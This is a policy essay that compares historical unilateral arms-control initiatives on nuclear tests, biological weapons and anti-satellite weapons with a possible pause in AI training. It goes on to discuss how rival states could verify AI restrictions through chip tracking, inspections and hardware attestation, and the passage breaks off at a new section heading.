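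The replies, too, served the interests of those who gave them. Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, Bush wanted fewer Soviet troops in Europe, and Gorbachev in 1991 wanted his warheads back. A first step seems to have worked best when it gave the rival's leader an occasion and a public justification for something he already had reason to do. Such a step is still useful, since leaders often fail to do what is in their interest, but these cases give little reason to expect a reply from a government that sees no advantage in one.

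These cases cannot show how often moving first works, because writers chose them for having worked. The three successes could have come from four attempts or from forty. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to list every comparable initiative before looking at the outcomes, including those that few historians mention because the rival ignored them.

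## Arms-control initiatives that were ignored, abandoned or exploited

Historians have written less about first steps that failed than about those that succeeded, but there are several examples in nuclear testing, biological weapons and anti-satellite weapons. In some cases, the rival did not respond. In one, both sides stopped testing for almost three years, until the state that had stopped first resumed with two days' notice. In another, the rival signed a treaty and secretly broke it.

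### The test halt that ended in 1961

Khrushchev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in March 1958, when his scientists had just finished a series, so he gave up little at first. The United States and Britain went ahead with dozens of tests they had planned for that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. All three then stopped in early November, as talks on a test ban began in Geneva.

This second halt had no agreed text and no inspectors. Each government could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but it could easily miss small ones underground and could not see whether the others were preparing new tests. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Neither side tested for another twenty months.

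On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded its first device within two days. By early November it had tested more than 50, including the largest bomb ever tested. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States responded within two weeks with small underground tests, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

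When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, Khrushchev was in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, and his weapons designers wanted to test larger warheads. Moscow had promised not to resume unless a Western power did, and it could point to France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960. Many American officials nevertheless remembered the resumption as a trick. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the memoirs of Jack Matlock, later Ronald Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, who recalled that many in the Reagan administration were determined "never to be taken in again".

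A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if each state monitored only training runs. A government could stockpile chips and prepare data during the pause, then start a larger run on the day it withdrew.

### Gorbachev's halt, 1985–1987

On 28 July 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped too. Gorbachev renewed it several times. In March 1986 he pledged to refrain until the next American test, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t* reported. The United States tested again that spring, but he still renewed the halt in May. Osgood would have advised this persistence, but it also showed Washington that it could keep testing without ending the halt. The Soviet Union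 resumed testing only in February 1987, after 19 months in which the United States had conducted more than 20 tests.

The Soviet Union gave up more the longer its halt in nuclear testing lasted. Gorbachev argued that a state cannot upgrade nuclear weapons without testing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). At the start, however, the Soviet Union seemed to be giving up little. Some American officials believed that it had rushed through an unusually large number of tests just beforehand. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up.

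Reagan was protecting a modernisation programme he had begun in 1981, which included the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. Soviet modernisation, meanwhile, had slowed. Some of Reagan's officials also thought, with some reason, that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan. Bidgood and Revill point out that a Soviet paper written before the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that limits on testing could restrict American work on directed-energy weapons.

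Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could detect all but the smallest underground tests. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors to settle doubts about cheating if the United States joined the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. The Reagan administration suddenly "began listening", according to Time magazine. The following summer, Gorbachev let a private group of American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site.

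Better verification could not have satisfied all of Reagan's conditions for a complete test ban. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985) called a ban a long-term objective that would have to wait for deep arms reductions, a better balance of conventional forces and a time when nuclear deterrence was less essential. A presidential directive four days later concluded that the United States would have to conduct tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

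The way Gorbachev made the offer also counted against it. His private letter reached Washington only a day before the public announcement, which Matlock considered typical of Moscow when it expected no agreement. American officials then rushed to invite Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and the White House announced the invitation just before Gorbachev announced his halt. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Both governments were seeking publicity, and each treated the other's proposal as a stunt.

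A year later, FBIS (1986), the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought that Gorbachev had designed his August extension mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. It did appeal to some of them, including the Los Angeles Times, whose editorial *Back to the Test Ban* (1986) complained that Reagan's refusal served no realistic strategy for reducing nuclear arms. Gorbachev answered the charge of propaganda at a meeting with American congressmen in April 1986, quoted by the National Security Archive, where he asked why the United States did not "catch Gorbachev at his word" by accepting.

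Reagan could have tested Soviet sincerity by suspending American nuclear tests for a few months. He never did, which suggests that continuing the tests mattered more to him than his doubts about Gorbachev. In August 1986 a State Department spokesman said that a halt was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, an objection that would have applied even if the Soviet offer was sincere.

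### Whether an unanswered step can prepare a later one

Bidgood and Revill think that Gorbachev's halt helped revive talks on testing. American and Soviet experts visited each other's test sites in January 1988 and ran a joint experiment to measure explosions later that year. In 1990 the two countries ratified two treaties from the 1970s limiting the size of underground explosions. But Reagan had first proposed exchanging visits in September 1984, almost a year before the halt, so the visits might have happened without it. Tong Zhao, who contributed a comment to the study, gives the Americans much of the credit for raising the technical obstacles with Moscow instead of ignoring the offer.

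The evidence is better for a second Soviet halt to testing. In October 1991 Gorbachev included a one-year suspension of tests in his reply to Bush's nuclear cuts, and Yeltsin later extended it. Moscow gave up little, because it had not tested for a year and Kazakhstan had just closed the main test site. Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel, who credits this halt with prompting a bipartisan bill in Congress to suspend American tests. Bush objected to the suspension, but in October 1992 he signed the larger spending bill that contained it. The United States has not tested since. France also stopped in 1992, although it held a final series in 1995 and 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

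Gorbachev had made much the same offer in 1985 and 1991, but the situation in the United States had changed. The weapons programmes of the early 1980s were ending, and the Soviet threat had faded. The reply also came from Congress rather than the president. A first mover that fails to persuade a president may give legislators an argument they can use years later, though China has no equivalent of a Congress that can overrule the leadership.

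The halt that ended in 1961 had the opposite effect, making American officials more suspicious of Gorbachev's offer a generation later. An unanswered step may therefore help a later one if the state keeps its word, but do harm if the state ends its restraint abruptly.

Some halts last without leading to any agreement. India and Pakistan each declared a halt to nuclear testing after their 1998 tests and have kept to it through repeated crises. In another comment in Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar argues that such steps can be useful even if negotiations never follow, because they gain time and make a rival more predictable.

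### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating. It would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He also supported a British proposal for a treaty banning these weapons and said he hoped other nations would follow.

The United States gave up little by taking this step, according to its own advisers. A presidential science committee had concluded that biological weapons acted slowly, spoiled in storage and were too unpredictable for the battlefield. They also added little to a nuclear deterrent. Participants in a National Security Council meeting judged their value for retaliation "not great". After large-scale trials, the army believed that an attack could work, but it had limited stocks and means of delivery.

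Nixon had other reasons to act. Scientists were petitioning against the government's use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a 1964 CIA report had warned that many poorer countries could acquire biological weapons. The United States, with its nuclear arsenal, stood to lose if such cheap weapons spread. Nixon kept American chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more than biological ones.

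The United States began destroying its biological weapons stocks in 1971, with wide publicity, and later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted laboratory. But a senior Russian academic told researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. A defensive laboratory grows many of the same organisms as an offensive one, so visitors could see only what was happening in one building that day.

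American agencies made matters worse. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the FBI and the army had been using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they kept sending messages that the United States was running a secret biological programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

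The effect of this deception is uncertain. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the larger decision to violate the treaty. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. Either way, a government was trying to reassure a rival while telling it through another channel that the reassurance was false. An AI pause would face a similar risk if an intelligence agency kept exaggerating its country's secret AI projects to unsettle an adversary.

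The Soviet government appeared to reciprocate. It had insisted on handling biological and chemical weapons in one treaty, but American diplomats noticed signs of a change in August 1970. In 1971 the Soviet government proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. The two governments then rewrote the British draft, dropping its ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

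At the end of 1971, after agreeing on the text of the Biological Weapons Convention but before signing it, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme became the largest that any country has undertaken, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Reserve factories could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start.

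Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American officials then raised it with Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo documents show that he knew about it, although his military officials also habitually lied to him. He was reassuring the West with visible troop withdrawals at the time, so a rival's honesty about visible weapons is weak evidence about hidden ones, even when both are under the same leader.

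### Harm and reciprocity

Even if the Soviet Union exploited American restraint, as Nixon's critics can say, the United States would not necessarily have been safer without it. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and defensive research continued. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems for biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. An American stock of anthrax could not have protected either from infection and would have added little to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

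Keeping the American programme might not have stopped the Soviet one either, since the Soviet Union started its programme in 1928, when no other country had one. The convention may still have done some harm by making Western governments less alert to the danger, since nobody outside knew how much the Soviet Union was hiding.

The single-round game shows why a state might reasonably move first when it has little to lose. If it would lose only 0.1 instead of 1 by being exploited, moving first is reasonable as long as it sees at least about a 5% chance that its rival is benign. Nixon could give up weapons he considered nearly useless without trusting the Soviet Union. Because he valued them so little, his decision gave Moscow little evidence of how the United States would treat weapons it valued.

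The step failed to produce real reciprocity. The Soviet Union changed its diplomatic position and signed a treaty, but it kept its weapons. It also had reasons to sign besides Nixon's example, including its quarrel with China and its interest in nuclear arms agreements. Without inspectors, the treaty restrained only governments that chose to comply. In Kydd's model, a hostile state has to restrain itself for a while to win trust, but the Soviet leadership gained the appearance of restraint without practising it.

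Christopher Park, also writing in Bidgood and Revill's study, doubts that any amount of openness could prove that a country has no biological weapons programme. He suggests smaller assurances, such as publishing what the armed forces teach about these weapons and how officials review secret defensive research. A large attack needs training and doctrine, so their absence would be some evidence that a country isn't planning one.

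### Anti-satellite weapons

In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others refrained. The Soviet Union had tested such weapons since 1968 and already had a working system, so the pledge preserved a Soviet lead. The United States could track launches to see whether the tests had stopped. It was still developing its own weapon, a missile fired from a fighter jet, and in September 1985 used it to destroy an American satellite.

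Congress was more receptive than the president. In December 1985 it barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them, and the air force later cancelled the missile. As with nuclear tests in 1992, the American response came from legislators who already doubted the weapon's value.

The United States moved first in April 2022 by pledging not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the earth or from aircraft. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that no American missile had destroyed a satellite since 2008, so the United States gave up little. It kept missiles that could destroy satellites, and a later government could drop the pledge without asking Congress. The United States also relies heavily on satellites, so it benefits if no country conducts such tests.

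Anyone with the right sensors could check compliance with the pledge, because a destroyed satellite leaves a cloud of debris. The State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. In November 2021, Russia blew up an old Soviet satellite, and the debris became a hazard to the International Space Station, according to *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests* (2023).

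Canada followed in May 2022 and New Zealand in July. By 2023, 34 countries had joined the United States, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions (SpaceNews, 2023). Fifty-four companies from 17 countries have also signed a statement of support.

Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite in a test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Russia and China voted against the resolution opposing such tests, and India abstained. The 34 countries that followed the United States in renouncing these tests had never conducted one. Likewise, if 34 countries without leading AI companies promised to cap training runs, the largest runs would continue as before.

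Russia and China have long proposed a treaty that would ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. The American pledge covers neither, and it leaves a state free to build anti-satellite missiles as long as it doesn't test them destructively. UN talks in July 2026 were still divided over which capabilities to regulate, how to verify limits and where to start, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*.

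Agreement became less likely in September 2026, when the United States acknowledged operating weapons in orbit, as CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported. These weapons do not violate the American pledge, which covers only one kind of test, but they make it easier to argue that Washington had chosen a restriction that spared its own plans. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, again called for a binding treaty, according to JawaPos' *Usai AS Akui Operasikan Senjata di Orbit* (2026). VietNamNet's *Phản ứng của Nga và Trung Quốc khi Mỹ đưa vũ khí* reports that Moscow plans to submit drafts to the General Assembly in October and that China appealed to the United States to stop expanding its military capabilities in space.

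Russia has also pledged not to be the first to place weapons in outer space. According to Sarah Erickson's comment in Bidgood and Revill's study, it has put this idea before the General Assembly every year since 2014, and two more states joined the pledge in 2025. Erickson thinks the United States should be as persistent, since the General Assembly has endorsed the American pledge in only one resolution. But Russia's persistence has not won over the United States, and each country has gained support for a restriction that suits it better than its rival.

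The activity a pledge restricts may also matter less than the activities it still allows. Armed forces are using only non-destructive means against satellites in current military operations, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). A state can jam a satellite's signals without breaking the 2022 pledge.

### Causes of failure

These initiatives probably didn't fail only because the first steps required too little sacrifice to convince anyone. Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests in 1963 and Bush's cuts in 1991 also required little sacrifice, and both drew quick replies.

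| First step | Cost to the first mover | What matching it would cost the rival | Could each side detect cheating? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low | Little, as underground tests could continue | Mostly | Treaty within eight weeks |
| Nixon, biological weapons, 1969 | Low | A programme it soon chose to expand | No | Treaty, broken in secret |
| Andropov, anti-satellite weapons, 1983 | Low | A new missile | Yes, for tests | None from the president, later a ban by Congress |
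| Gorbachev, nuclear tests, 1985 | Low at first, then rising | Tests for a new generation of weapons | Mostly | No halt, but an invitation to measure a test |
| Bush, tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Weapons it already wanted to withdraw | Hardly | Matching promises within eight days |
| United States, anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Tests of a weapon against American satellites | Yes, for tests | At least 34 followers, but not Russia or China |

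In these cases, whether the rival reciprocated was more closely related to what it would have had to give up than to what the first mover gave up. Bidgood and Revill reach a similar conclusion, suggesting that unilateral initiatives may work better once weapons development has levelled off. They advise a state to move when it and its rival are at similar stages of modernisation. This is discouraging for a pause in AI training, because AI development is not close to levelling off in either the United States or China.

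However, the comparison has a weakness, because a government that refuses a restriction goes on building, and its plans can then look more fixed in hindsight than they were. This is less of a concern in Reagan's case, because he had launched his programme four years before Gorbachev's offer. The evidence is weaker for Russia and China in 2022, which may have objected as much to who made the proposal as to what it contained. Zhao thinks Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible measure more if Washington proposes it than if a third country does. He would have the United States encourage other countries to lead, though this would mean giving up the credit.

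Poor verification explains less about refusals than one might expect. Rivals declined the 1985 and 2022 offers even though outsiders could have detected most cheating, while the Soviet Union accepted a ban on biological weapons partly because nobody could check compliance. When violations are hard to detect, a rival may therefore be more likely to pretend to reciprocate than to decline, and the first mover could easily mistake the pretense for success.

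How an initiative is announced is not the only thing that affects whether a rival suspects propaganda. Bush, like Gorbachev in 1985, told his rival privately and went public almost at once, but by the time Bush did so, he and Gorbachev knew each other well. Officials who dismiss an offer can also be wrong. Bowen judges that American assessments of a Soviet arms-control proposal in May 1955 and of Soviet troop cuts in 1956 were incorrect.

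Sometimes states distrust an offer because of what the state making it has already done. In February 2019 Russia offered not to deploy land-based intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had not deployed its own. NATO governments believed that Russia had already deployed one, in violation of the 1987 treaty, so matching the offer would have left Russia with an advantage. Russia had displayed the disputed missile to foreign officials that January, but most NATO governments paid little attention. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, believes that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe, although he acknowledges the objection that Russia may have been unable to build more missiles.

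An AI company or government that called for a pause just after finishing its largest training run would face the same suspicion. Its rival could object, as Reagan did in 1985, that it was being asked to stop before catching up.

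## Whether a rival can check AI restraint

States have often failed to limit arms even when a limit would have saved both sides money. The usual explanation is that each side feared the other would secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by giving inspectors full access. They argue that states refuse this access because they fear what else the inspectors would learn.

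### Why states refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. A deal would spare both the cost of an arms race, but it holds only if the watching state is likely enough to catch any cheating.

Suppose the deal is worth up to 10 to the watched state. Secret arming costs the state 1 a round and has a 10% chance each round of succeeding, which would bring a gain of 50. A round of cheating is then worth 4 on average, before counting the possible loss of the deal. The state loses the deal if it succeeds, because its new weapon becomes public, or if its rival catches it first. To deter cheating, the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. If secret arming had a 20% chance of succeeding, the rival would need an 88% chance of catching it.

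Satellites and spies may catch enough cheating to deter it, in which case the states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the watched state has to admit inspectors. While looking for banned weapons, they may also discover where its defences are weak, and the watching state may then gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose it would do so if inspections were thorough enough to catch more than 60% of cheating. If secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding, inspections must catch at least 33% of cheating to deter it, so the states can agree on a level between 33% and 60%. If the chance is 20%, any inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal enough for the watching state to exploit.

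If inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, some deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because military factories were hard to tell from civilian ones, and soldiers from reservists. Inspectors could have checked those too, but Britain refused to admit them because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. In the 1960s, an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement once satellites could monitor missiles.

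Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A government that has paused its AI training could look guilty in the same way if it kept foreign inspectors out of a data centre that its armed forces also used.

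Officials can also use secrecy as an excuse to resist inspections. Before the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The Americans had dropped their demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" after realising that they could not accept such inspections at home. The inspections that the two sides agreed on included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. In a more recent book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

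### What AI inspectors could take away

An inspector with enough access to an AI data centre might steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Inspecting a missile factory doesn't carry the same risk, because the inspector cannot leave with a missile. Training code could also reveal methods that took a company years to develop. If the armed forces used the same chips, records of what the chips ran might show what the military was using AI for.

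Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies and expect international controls on military AI to fail. They ask how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's other sources of power. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no wider security concern. Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to distinguish, but AI is likely to spread throughout the armed forces and the economy.

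This argument is strong against a ban on military AI alone but weaker against a cap on all large training runs, since inspectors would not have to decide which runs were military. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to check by banning civilian motor vehicles too, at great economic cost. A general cap on AI training would likewise be easier to check but would hold back commercial AI.

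Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. A ban on AI-enabled attacks on power grids would do this, although states could respond only after an attack had caused damage. Such a ban would not help with a loss of control over an AI system, because the catastrophe itself might be the first visible sign.

### What an outsider can see

Large data centres are the easiest to observe. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main clue. Power use can show that a site is busy, but not reliably whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

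Sales records show more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located sites holding only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could probably find more. New chips are easier to follow because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need.

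Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the weakest part of any agreement would be finding undeclared chips that states already own. This becomes harder as developers need less computing power to build a dangerous system, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The eight proposals they reviewed focus more on controlling sites already under supervision.

To check a training run, inspectors need access to the site. One method is for the operator to log what every chip does and for inspectors to rerun a sample of the logged work. Inspectors then check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 95% of them, leaving 360,000 unexplained. If a banned run took 5 million chip-hours, this site could not have hidden one in that month, but 14 such sites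 working together could have. Inspectors would therefore have to cover many sites, not just the largest.

Tests before release are hard for a rival to check. It can read the published results and try the released product, but it cannot tell whether the developer left out an alarming result or tested a different version. A chip with a sealed area called a trusted execution environment can sign a record of the code it ran there. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proof that a particular model produced a particular output as achievable in the near term. But such a proof does not show whether the tests were any good, and the science of testing AI is still immature.

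In internal deployment, a developer uses a model inside the company, perhaps to help build the next one, without releasing it, so outsiders have no product to examine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on AI research. It explains that such research leaves little trace because about half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

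The task is less hopeless because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people are relevant to the most advanced work, few enough for interviews and whistleblower schemes to be useful. But as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

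Military use is the hardest to observe, because the evidence lies in secret software at sites that no government wants to open.

The table ranks the restrictions from easiest to hardest to observe. The ranking is a judgement, and the relative order of training runs and pre-release tests is its most debatable part.

| What a state restricts | What a rival can see from outside | What closer checks could expose |
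|---|---|---|
| Building or running large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power use | Weak points in the site's security |
| Buying AI chips | Many sales, but not every location | Military and commercial customers |
| Large training runs | Activity at a large site, but not its purpose | Training methods and model weights |
| Release without testing | The product and any published results | Dangerous capabilities and ways to exploit them |
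| Internal deployment | Almost nothing | Unreleased models and research plans |
| Military use | Almost nothing | War plans and weapons |

This ranking is a problem for a first mover because the most visible restrictions are often the most burdensome, and moving first reduces the need for trust only if the rival can see the restriction. Satellites could confirm a halt to all large data-centre construction, but the halt would also hold back hospitals, banks and every other user of AI. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would be a much smaller burden, but nobody could check it.

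A government could compromise by adopting a visible restriction on a small scale. It might stop construction at one named site for six months and publish its companies' chip purchases so the rival could look for signs that the work had moved elsewhere. If the rival stopped work at a comparable site, the two could then negotiate access for inspectors.

### What exists and what needs development

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six ways to check large-scale AI use: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need relatively little preparation. States could probably get round the first three, which are technical, until engineers make substantial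 progress.

Using several methods matters because each will miss some violations. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, together they would have an 88% chance, compared with 66% for only the three that rely on people. Even 66% is too high, because a government that can frighten its researchers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

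*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the most specific time estimates, which date from November 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts methods by readiness without giving years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) focuses on what the United States could do in about a year. The table combines these estimates with Baker and colleagues' assessment.

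| Method | State of development | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results | Little preparation |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Technically possible now, if governments grant access | No technical delay |
| A register of chips and their owners | Highly feasible | Under one year |
| Checks on the location, user and use of exported chips | Near-term | About one year |
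| A secure processor fitted beside existing chips to prove their location | Needs design and testing | One to two years, plus a year to make and fit |
| Secure proof of location built into new chips | Needs development | At least two years, plus more than a year to replace old chips |
| Proof of what a training run did, and meters or off-switches on chips | Still in research | No date given |

The estimates of how many years these methods will take assume that somebody is developing them. Seventeen months after proof of location built into chips was estimated to need at least two years, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed it as needing research. The same paper found that the methods treaties most need are among the least ready.

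Physical inspections can substitute for some of the missing technology. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that each group could still answer text queries, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as possible with minor changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors any code. The rival would therefore learn less about how the models work, although its inspectors would still need access to the building.

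Much of the remaining work concerns hardware attestation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as signed evidence from a device about its identity, configuration and operating state. The signature is useful only if both governments trust the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding part of this problem by recording traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence to analyse, but it would not find undeclared sites.

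### Hardware that verifies and hardware that enforces

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, usually inside a tamper-proof case. It can report what the chip has done or prevent the chip from doing certain things. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could come to trust such a device.

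Each state would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply its own processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. Independent testers could also examine a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. Yet one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

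Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the hardware only verifies compliance, and in the other it enforces a shared set of rules. They argue that comprehensive agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, but their model allows only simple choices and outcomes. There are good reasons to think verification alone may be more stable.

Hardware that enforces limits could give a rival power over a state's chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that one side could exploit a deliberate flaw in a licensing system to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that would make the agreement less secure for the state whose chips were at risk. A government that feared a shutdown during a crisis might refuse the hardware or secretly prepare to do without it. If the hardware only reported what chips did, a false alarm might damage trust, but both sides'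 chips would keep working.

Enforcement could also slow a state's response to cheating. Suppose a rival gets round its locks and the victim notices after one round, but needs three more to free its own chips. The rival then has an advantage for four rounds instead of one, which raises the discount factor needed to deter a hostile state from 0.50 to 0.84. If the hardware only verified compliance, the victim could respond as soon as it saw the violation.

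The case for enforcement is strongest when a single violation could do permanent damage. A state gains little from learning that its rival has trained an uncontrollable system if nobody can undo the result, whereas a lock might have prevented the training. Aarne and Petrie's safeguards against abuse include requiring designated approvers to agree on rule changes, putting time limits on updates and keeping a basic set of fallback rules. These would make enforcement less threatening, but two rivals that had stopped cooperating might never agree on an update.

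### Proving restraint and checking a reply

A state that moves first can provide evidence of its restraint without its rival's agreement. It can publish a list of its data centres and their power use, invite foreign inspectors to count chips, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders witness its tests. It can also choose which sites to open and move unrelated secrets out of them beforehand. An American government could do all this while China was deciding whether to respond.

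The evidence would cover only what the first mover had declared. Inspectors who watched 50 idle data centres would still not know whether there was another. Inspections at declared sites would not have been enough to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme either, because the Soviet government denied that it existed. The rival would therefore have to combine the first mover's declarations with its own satellites, spies and sales records.

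Checking the rival's reply is harder to do alone, although export rules help the United States somewhat. Avellar and Grunewald describe how American regulators, exporters or accredited auditors could check where exported chips are, who uses them and whether they serve a prohibited purpose. Washington could make such checks a condition of sale without a treaty, but they would not cover chips made in China.

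American restraint would be easier to observe than Chinese restraint, because journalists and investors follow American AI companies closely. During the Cold War, American officials saw their country's openness as a disadvantage and pressed for inspections, which Moscow resisted. If the United States moved first, China could learn much about the restriction from public sources, but American officials might struggle to tell whether China had reciprocated. If China moved first, it would have to open more of its sites to be believed.

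Rivals could improve their ability to check each other before they agree on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. They looked at whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. One precedent they cite is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons.

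A government could follow that example by publishing its designs for verification hardware and inviting the rival's engineers to look for flaws. It would give up little AI capability, and each flaw they reported would make a later cap on training easier to check. But a hostile rival might keep the most useful flaws to itself.

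## What governments and AI companies have tried

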